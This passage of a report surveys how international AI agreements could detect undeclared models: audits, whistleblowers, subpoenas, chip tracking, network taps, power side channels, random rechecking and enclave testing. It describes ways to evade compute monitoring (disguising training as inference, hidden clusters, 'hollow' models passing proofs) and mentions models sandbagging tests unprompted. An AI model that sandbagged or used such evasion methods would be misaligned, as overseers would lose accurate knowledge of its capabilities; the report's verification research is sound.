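| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and compute accounts, with authority to examine anything | Major runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Possibly early 2027 |
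| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Yes, even relatively small ones | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors working at either level could not find a model that a company was hiding. At level 2, they see some compute records, but they assume that the parts they sample are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. They can reasonably assume this when they are looking for careless safety work, but not when they are checking an agreement whose parties have a reason to cheat.

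METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to level 2, with some features of level 3. The team has unusually free access to tools and people, and Anthropic doesn't pay it. But level 3 would also require authority to examine any system or decision, full compute accounts, several auditors, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports.

Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. A company could have distilled a strong model with less compute, or trained it before the auditors arrived. To detect it, the auditors would have to find the stored model itself. They would also be relying on monitoring equipment that a determined company might have tampered with, which level 4 addresses with cryptographic and hardware checks.

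Developing the technology and persuading companies to grant the authority are harder than finding the money. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit around $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. A frontier company spends far more on a single training run. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce and so have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about how little the cheaper audits can detect.

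### Staff as a source

Employees can reveal a model that no assessor has thought to ask about, so a widely used model is hard to keep secret. Suppose 200 people know about an undeclared model, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

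Real employees don't decide independently. They have the same employer, often own its shares, and can all see what happens to a colleague who speaks up. If fear reduced each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.25%, the chance that at least one of the 200 would report would fall from 87% to 39%. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a company has nothing to report, especially if its staff are afraid.

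California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. It covers employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer working on a secret training run might not belong to the protected group. The law doesn't require companies to list their models either, so having an unreported one would not in itself be a breach.

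An agreement could do better by making an undeclared model a violation in itself and protecting anyone who reports one, including contractors and data centre staff. Brundage and colleagues would add rewards, at their highest assurance level, for people who disclose theft or computing power that a company hasn't accounted for.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

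The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

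An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to decide between these accounts. A company needs to stop staff from passing on some secrets, even to an evaluator. But whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who wants to tell an assessor something now has a strong reason to ask for permission first. The approved list makes this worse, because Apollo can't hear much in confidence from an employee who isn't on it.

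In a statement quoted by thezvi, Balesni describes watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

### Compulsory demands

Governments can sometimes compel developers to provide information. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month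 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Lawsuits can also force developers to hand over documents, because each side can usually demand relevant evidence from the other. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could ask for internal records about the models involved, including unreleased models.

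A compulsory demand has advantages over a voluntary assessment because the company can't withdraw silently and executives who lie under oath risk prosecution. An agency could ask for a sworn list of every model above a certain capability, with the dates of training and first internal use, and for existing documents such as METR's unredacted report. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to read that report and learn whatever else the company knows about its acceleration.

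The FTC is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, though, which limits what it can ask. A model that no customer can use is relevant if the company has misled people about it, but its existence alone is not a consumer protection violation. Investigators also have to know what to ask for. A demand for documents about "released models and safety incidents" would not cover an unannounced research model, and the company's lawyers would have no duty to volunteer it.

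A developer's sworn list of its models would be more useful if embedded evaluators could compare it with compute records and with what staff told them. To hide a model, the company would then have to tell the same false story to its regulator, the evaluators and many of its own employees, and it would risk criminal penalties if any of them found out. Even if nobody found a stronger model, one could still exist. A rival government would also have to trust the agency that received the list, and neither China nor the United States would have much reason to accept a list that only the other's officials had checked.

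## Technical checks on compute use and test results

Governments that don't trust each other's officials need evidence that neither side can easily fake. Most proposals for producing it start with AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a verifier three goals: locate the chips, check that the known ones aren't doing a large training run, and confirm that test results come from the right model. By December 2026 researchers had built prototypes for monitoring chips and authenticating tests, but the hardware experiments covered a single chip or a few racks of servers, while a frontier data centre can hold more than 100,000 chips.

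### Four plans for verification

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods for detecting two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They grouped the methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, that country's permission, or special rules for advanced hardware. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, their proposals include satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, financial intelligence, whistleblowers, a registry of chip locations, detection of illegal chip sales, and inspections of data centres and chip factories. Neither violation covers a model that a party trained before the agreement began.

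Scher and Thiergart's third goal, authentic tests, could cover such a model if the party declared it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could check a whole agreement on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What the verifier would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Have the chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
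| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, and repeat some declared work on trusted chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
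| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several checks are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose network taps and power meters would each catch a secret training run seven times in ten. If their failures were unrelated, the two together would catch it about nine times in ten. But inspectors can install them only at data centres they know about, so both would miss a run on hidden chips.

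In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their main findings were that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, that detailed rules for mobile AI devices, especially weapons, would remain very hard to verify, and that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to check. Countries couldn't verify rules on computing in data centres in 2025, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

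### Finding the chips

Advanced AI chips are hard to make in secret. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that this will be enough for now, partly because governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

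Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining chips, roughly 3.36 million, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these are probably doing ordinary work, but together they could fill more than 300 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

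Inspectors also can't locate the chips from the owner's name alone. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips. It was looking for large sites and relied on public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with intelligence agencies should do better.

Satellite images can reveal a data centre, mainly through its cooling equipment. The method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that. Electricity data can narrow the search, though many factories use as much power. This detection limit is too high for some rules governments might want to enforce. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month.

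Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start doing this immediately. They also suggest a more technical alternative, in which each chip proves its rough location by replying to servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If a government extracted that key, it could reply from somewhere else, so the method needs chips that resist tampering better than today's.

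Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a developer can train one model across many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar view by examining which part of an agreement would fail first as training became more efficient. As violations need less compute, hidden chips become much harder to find, while monitored chips stay monitored. After two years of efficiency gains, about 800 H100s could match a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that is less than a tenth of the smallest number satellites can reliably detect. The search for hidden chips matters most at the start of an agreement, since new chips would come from monitored factories afterwards.

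A complete count of a party's chips shows how much training it could do, and therefore what capabilities it may be able to develop, but not which models it already has.

### Records from chips and networks

Verifiers then need to know what the chips have been used for. The operator declares this in a log, and verifiers look for evidence that the log is false or incomplete.

Chips can provide the evidence through attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of the code or model it ran. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its control software carries an approved signature. It then signs a report containing a fingerprint of what it has loaded, and the verifier checks the signature.

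The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore recognise a model without seeing its weights.

Attestation would provide the most precise evidence, but rival countries would have to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. China would have little reason to trust a key that an American company had installed, and the United States would have as little reason to trust a Chinese chip. New security features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

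Devices outside the chips avoid some of this, because they can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. The verifier would later choose some hashes and ask for the matching data. A secure facility would check the data and repeat the computation without showing either to the verifier. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the verifier received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

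Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. They have published only a design, which assumes that guards or cameras stop anyone from carrying data out of the building.

Taps at the edge of a data centre are better at catching a hidden model in use than one in training. If staff elsewhere relied on an undeclared model, its answers would have to pass through the taps and wouldn't match the declared work. But AI agents that did research entirely inside the data centre might send very little out. Cankaya and colleagues suggest also tapping the network between the chips, which would capture some of the calculations directly.

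A verifier could restrict the network instead of recording it. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Such groups could serve customers efficiently but couldn't work together on a large run. Each group could still improve an existing model. At 40% efficiency, 128 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 23 days.

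### Power measurements

A power meter is much simpler than a network tap, and training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models (4 billion to 21 billion parameters) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

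They then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had seen only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule aimed at the weight updates raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but a verifier may not have a suitable rule when a new disguise appears.

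Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On another H200 setup, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

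These are impressive results for a method that needs no examples of cheating, but the model had only 168 million parameters. If 100,000 separately monitored chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the detector may raise constant alarms, so the verifier at least knows something is wrong. If the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss training without warning. Verifiers can run known training to check whether the detector detects it, but this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

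Installing meters on individual chips would be a large job, so a single meter for a whole data centre would be more practical. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight ways of hiding a run worked well, and the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, hiding runs this way took from nearly twice to more than three times as much compute to reach the same loss. But the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector.

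Reinforcement learning could be a problem for all three methods. The real recordings cover other kinds of training, and a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which may produce power readings similar to those of inference.

These experiments ask whether a chip is training. A limit on compute also requires the verifier to know how much work it did, and power is a poor guide to that. The energy needed for one operation depends on the data, the precision of the numbers and the chip's voltage. An expensive honest job can therefore use as much energy as a cheap honest job with a hidden one beside it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the uncertainty as

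β = largest hidden computation that the power readings can't rule out / the machine's full capacity for declared work

On Nvidia's older A100 chips, β was 1.16 with power readings alone. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a worst-case bound, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to match the expected energy still hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity. β fell to 0.059 when they assumed that the verifier could also repeat the declared work under the observed conditions and impose other restrictions.

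That is a great improvement, but 5.9% of a large data centre is still a lot of computing. If the same bound applied to 100,000 H100s, the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the full capacity of 5,900 chips, or about 5×10^25 FLOP over 100 days. Power meters seem better suited to confirming that chips reported as idle or switched off really are.

### Rechecking random samples

Repeating declared work gives much stronger evidence than measuring it from outside. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and gives the verifier a record containing hashes of the weights, data and code for each segment. The hashes prevent the developer from rewriting the record later. The verifier picks segments at random, and a trusted facility repeats them from the saved starting point to see whether it gets the same result.

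*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning and inference. It divides the work into blocks and repeats selected blocks inside a protected part of a chip. If the hashes of the recorded data match, nobody has altered the data. If the recomputed numbers also match, the provider did the calculation correctly. The numbers need only agree within a small tolerance, because different chips round slightly differently.

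Suppose the verifier rechecks each segment with a probability of 1%, and a secret run takes up 300 segments that the log describes as something else. The chance that the verifier picks at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The table shows how this depends on the size of the run, assuming that a segment is one day of computing on 100 H100s. At that size, 300 segments come to about 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

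| False segments | Hidden compute (FLOP) | Chance of detection if the verifier rechecks 1% | If it rechecks 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×10^21 | 1% | 5% |
| 30 | 10^23 | 26% | 79% |
| 300 | 10^24 | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 10^25 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Random checks are very good at detecting a large pretraining run but poor at detecting a small amount of fine-tuning. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would probably go undetected if the verifier rechecked only 1%.

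The 95% also assumes that the log covers every chip, because segments run on a hidden cluster can't be selected. The verifier must choose segments independently and unpredictably, after the developer has sent the hashes. A recheck must also always expose a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection from checking 300 segments would fall from 95% to 78%.

The recheck must also pass honest segments. A cluster of 100,000 chips produces 100,000 of these segments in 100 days. The verifier would recheck about 1,000 of them and could expect to find three of the 300 false ones. If 1% of honest segments failed because of rounding errors or lost files, the verifier would also get about ten false alarms, and would have to investigate all 13 cases before accusing anyone.

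The verifier could recheck a fixed number of records instead of a fixed share. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a party that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. The number of checks therefore doesn't have to grow with the data centre, but 0.1% of a larger total is a larger violation. In a log of a million segments, our 300 false segments would be only 0.03%, and 3,200 checks would have a 62% chance of finding at least one.

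Rechecking 1% of the work of 100,000 chips would take about 1,000 equally fast trusted chips. A government could afford that, but building a facility that both sides trust with the developers' code and weights is harder. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

### Proving which model took the test

A verifier can use hashes to make sure that a company doesn't submit a weak model for testing and use a strong one. The test itself can run in an enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner and runs only approved code. Chipmakers call this confidential computing. A test for two parties that don't trust each other could go as follows:

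1. The company gives the testers a hash of the model, and of the tools, prompts and settings that its staff use with it.
2. The testers give the company a hash of the test questions, so that neither side can change its material later.
3. Both sides read the code that will run the test.
4. The enclave loads the model and the test, checks the hashes, and releases only the score and a signed record.
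5. The verifier checks that the chips doing the company's real work are running a model with the same hash.

The first hash covers the tools so that the company can't test its model with worse tools than its staff use. The questions stay secret so that it can't train the model for them.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this kind of mutual privacy with AISI and Anthropic. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, they showed how both sides could inspect code and then run it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks companies and AI safety institutes could use the approach at scale today, but the article doesn't give the cost of the demonstration or the size of any model involved.

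*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026, citing earlier work, that confidential computing didn't yet support jobs across several AI chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. A model with 200 billion parameters wouldn't fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, because the parameters take up 200 gigabytes even at one byte each. A single chip would also be far too slow for a thorough test. One H100 would take around 16 years to run the set of 100 week-long tasks that would take 1,000 H100s about six days.

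Harack considers confidential computing good enough for most commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. It could run the tests and repeat samples of declared work. Each side's data centres would produce hashes as they worked, using either devices on the network or security features in the chips. The neutral facility would use those hashes to confirm that it had received the real data.

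A fixed test in an enclave may also miss what a more flexible tester would find. Good elicitation involves trying something, looking at the result and trying something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that people or AI agents could do this inside a secure facility. Human testers might remember and leak what they saw, so AI testers may be better if both sides can trust them.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted chip. It shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as a model's weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the proof doesn't establish that the model is the one the company relies on. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites 2026 work showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs using little compute.

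### Checking the model in everyday use

Chips that can sign a record of the model they are running would make the fifth step of the test easy. Without them, the verifier can examine the model's answers using a statistical test that *DiFR* (2025) describes. The operator declares the model, its numerical precision, the settings for choosing each token and the random seed. The verifier runs the declared model over a sample of recorded questions and answers, and measures how far the recorded answers differ from what the declared model should have produced. Rounding causes small differences, but a different model or setting should cause larger ones.

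Rechecking samples is one of the few technical ways to reveal a stored model from before the agreement. A company might declare that a group of chips is serving its public model to customers while its staff use them to run a stronger model for AI research. The rechecked samples wouldn't match the public model. But the check is likely to catch the company only if it uses the hidden model heavily. A single task of a billion tokens, on a model with 200 billion active parameters, would take up about an eighth of one segment in the earlier example. A verifier that rechecked 1% of segments would miss it at least 99 times in 100.

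Companies also change their models constantly, and every round of training produces a new hash, even if it barely affects what the model can do. Comparing hashes can't show how large the change was, because even a slight adjustment produces an unrelated hash. The agreement would have to require companies to register every version in use but allow small updates without a full test, perhaps up to a certain amount of further training. Rechecking the training records could then confirm that an update was as small as the company said.

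These checks do not ensure that a declaration is complete. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, says that an enclave could catch an attempt to secretly substitute a weaker model only if the stronger one later ran on chips that the verifier was checking.

### Forecasts and pilots

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reported in 2025 that experts disagreed about whether and when hardware could verify agreements between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

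The table compares some forecasts with progress by December 2026, and shows which kinds of latent capability each method can reveal.

| Method | What it can reveal | Forecast | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records, satellites, inspections | Ability within reach | Inspections possible immediately | Owners known for most chips, locations for far fewer |
| Attestation by chips | Unreleased models that run on those chips | Several years for new features | Confidential computing on sale, but not secure against great powers |
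| Network taps | Unreleased models whose outputs leave the data centre | Perhaps several months for devices outside the chips | Published design and a pilot under way |
| Power meters | New unreleased models during training | More research needed | Tests on single chips; simulations of data centres |
| Rechecked samples | Unreleased models in large training runs or heavy use | A few years for a full system | Pilot under way |
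| Tests in an enclave or with a zero-knowledge proof | Abilities of declared models that the test brings out; sandbagging by swapping models | Minimal versions soon, according to Scher and Thiergart in 2024 | Joint demonstration by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic |

Only tests can reveal unelicited ability, and authenticating a test doesn't make it better at finding that ability. If a model sandbags without being instructed to, the enclave will correctly certify a score that understates the model's ability. Repeating the computation wouldn't help either, because it would reproduce the same poor answers.

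Two companies are running pilots in 2026 to turn designs into working systems. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks, choosing its own tests and publishing its results, including failures. This is valuable because inventors have so far done most of the testing of their own methods.

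The optimistic forecasts assumed serious investment, so the pilots don't show that those forecasts were wrong. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Two years later, Amodo describes network taps, power analysis and methods for proving that a chip's memory has been wiped as work in progress. A system built for one rack will also need much more work before it can handle a data centre with thousands of racks.

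An agreement in early 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could watch operators switch chips off, or separate them into small groups by removing network cables. These measures are crude, but both sides could understand them, and neither would have to trust the other's chips.

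## How hidden capability affects what parties agree to

When parties negotiate a limit, each judges the proposal by what it knows about its own models, and its rival knows less about them. A limit that appears to require equal concessions may require none from one side, or may make that side give up a model that nobody else has heard of.

### A cap on test scores

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder sells the best public model, which scores 160 on a capability index, and secretly has another that scores 170. Alder knows that Birch's best model scores 155. They are negotiating a cap on the score of any model either company may have. The table shows how much room each has under three possible caps. A negative number means the company already has a model above the cap.

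| Cap | Alder's room, as Birch sees it | Alder's real room | Birch's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| 165 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 175 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

A cap of 150 would immediately force both companies to withdraw models that customers pay for, so neither is likely to propose it. It would more probably come from a government that thinks today's models are already too dangerous. If both companies complied, Birch would gain, because the cap would erase Alder's lead. But if Alder withdrew its public model and secretly kept its unreleased one, its lead would grow from 15 points to 20.

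Suppose Birch's best model scores 155 and Alder's best known model scores 160, but Alder also has a secret model that scores 170. Birch might propose a cap of 165, which would give it ten points of room and apparently give Alder five. If Alder refuses, Birch will wonder why a company whose best model scores 160 objects to that cap. If Alder asks to keep its 170 model, it reveals the secret. Alder could instead suggest a general exemption for models trained before the agreement, which would look like ordinary protection for products on sale. Alder would then keep its 170 model, while Birch could not go beyond 165 as long as the cap lasted.

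A cap of 175 would not constrain anyone on the first day, but Alder could propose it and appear to accept a limit that would soon bind. At 1.9 points a month, the recent pace of public Claude models, Alder would reach the cap in under three months and Birch in ten and a half. A three-month agreement would barely slow Alder, but a year-long one would make it wait while Birch caught up. Alder therefore has a reason to want a high cap for a short time.

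The agreement must also specify what happens to a model that is already above the cap. Deletion is hard to prove because the company may have another copy. Banning the model's use leaves a working model in storage. Exempting it rewards whoever trained the most before signing and gives every company a reason to rush a training run before the deadline.

Both companies could avoid some of this by giving their best scores to a neutral body before discussing numbers. The body would tell them only whether a proposed cap would affect an existing model. Birch could still work out Alder's score by proposing one cap after another, and the arrangement wouldn't help if Alder left out the 170.

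### Why inspections can make a deal harder

Alder may want secrecy even if it never intends to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under an arms agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the first state keeps inspectors out, so that the other has only spies and satellites, a deal can hold only if

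δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the value that the deal creates. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if the other side catches and punishes it, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the cheat gives to the future. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. The expected gain is about 5 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least 44%. If spies and satellites detect only 30% of these attempts, the first state has to let inspectors in, and they may learn things that would help the other side in a conflict.

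The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a state has succeeded in arming, which is a poor assumption for unreleased AI models. A developer could finish a prohibited model, hide it and keep benefiting from the deal, so the temptation to cheat would be even greater than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq did so because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which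 spies could count without inspections.

As in the Iraqi case, a developer's refusal to give inspectors access is weak evidence that it has a hidden AI model. A developer with no model above the cap may still refuse because an inspector would see its training methods or learn how far it is behind its competitors.

How bad the trade-off is depends on the technology. Daley, who applies the lessons of arms control to AI, draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe look at how easily an observer can distinguish the two uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter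 can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

Daley puts large AI data centres between these. They are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A stored model is a harder case than a data centre, because inspectors can't tell from its weights what anyone intends to use it for, and testing it thoroughly means examining one of the company's most valuable secrets.

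### Daley's argument about better monitoring

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. The example is a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor it. This would give both sides warning without stopping either from developing AI.

Data that seem harmless can be revealing. Records of chip availability may show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a series of signed totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI systems are getting better at combining such clues with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, so a government has to consider what a rival with much better tools might extract from stored records years later. It therefore shares less, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. The other side then asks for more access,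 and the first government becomes more worried about spying.

Domestic politics can speed this up. In 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody was sure how practical it was. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement would have a similar argument about hidden models, because nobody can prove that a rival has none.

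Daley proposes several remedies:

- The inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on, and testers should measure how much the permitted data reveal.
- Independent teams should try to defeat the monitoring under conditions agreed beforehand. A trusted panel could keep dangerous details secret but publish its conclusions and margins of error.
- Both countries should test the technology together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for two decades before the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but AI would need much shorter cycles.
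- The agreement should provide for quick challenges and graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

These measures would slow the cycle but not end it. Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring could keep a determined state from learning more than it should. Amodo, which builds verification tools, is more optimistic that countries could check a narrow set of claims without exposing weights or training data.

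Better monitoring can narrow the room for a deal, but the argument doesn't show that it usually does. Coe and Vaynman's Cold War evidence partly supports the opposite view. Most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could watch from outside, so better satellites should have made more agreements possible. The risk of narrowing the room for a deal seems greatest with monitoring tools that need the other side's cooperation.

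Daley would still begin with training compute, because large runs leave evidence early enough to act on. Compute is only a warning sign, and Daley expects the parties to replace it as models gain abilities in other ways. A warning system also needs both parties to be willing, and a country that expects its lead to bring a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival. The country with the unreleased models may be the only one that knows whether it has such a lead.

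### Race models and a rival's strength

In formal models of technology races, rivals do not always behave more safely when they know each other's real capabilities.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first advanced AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the hostility between the teams. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

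When two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability x sets its safety at x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at the difference between them divided by e, again up to 1. The table applies these formulas to a few cases.

| Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk if teams know neither capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
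|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
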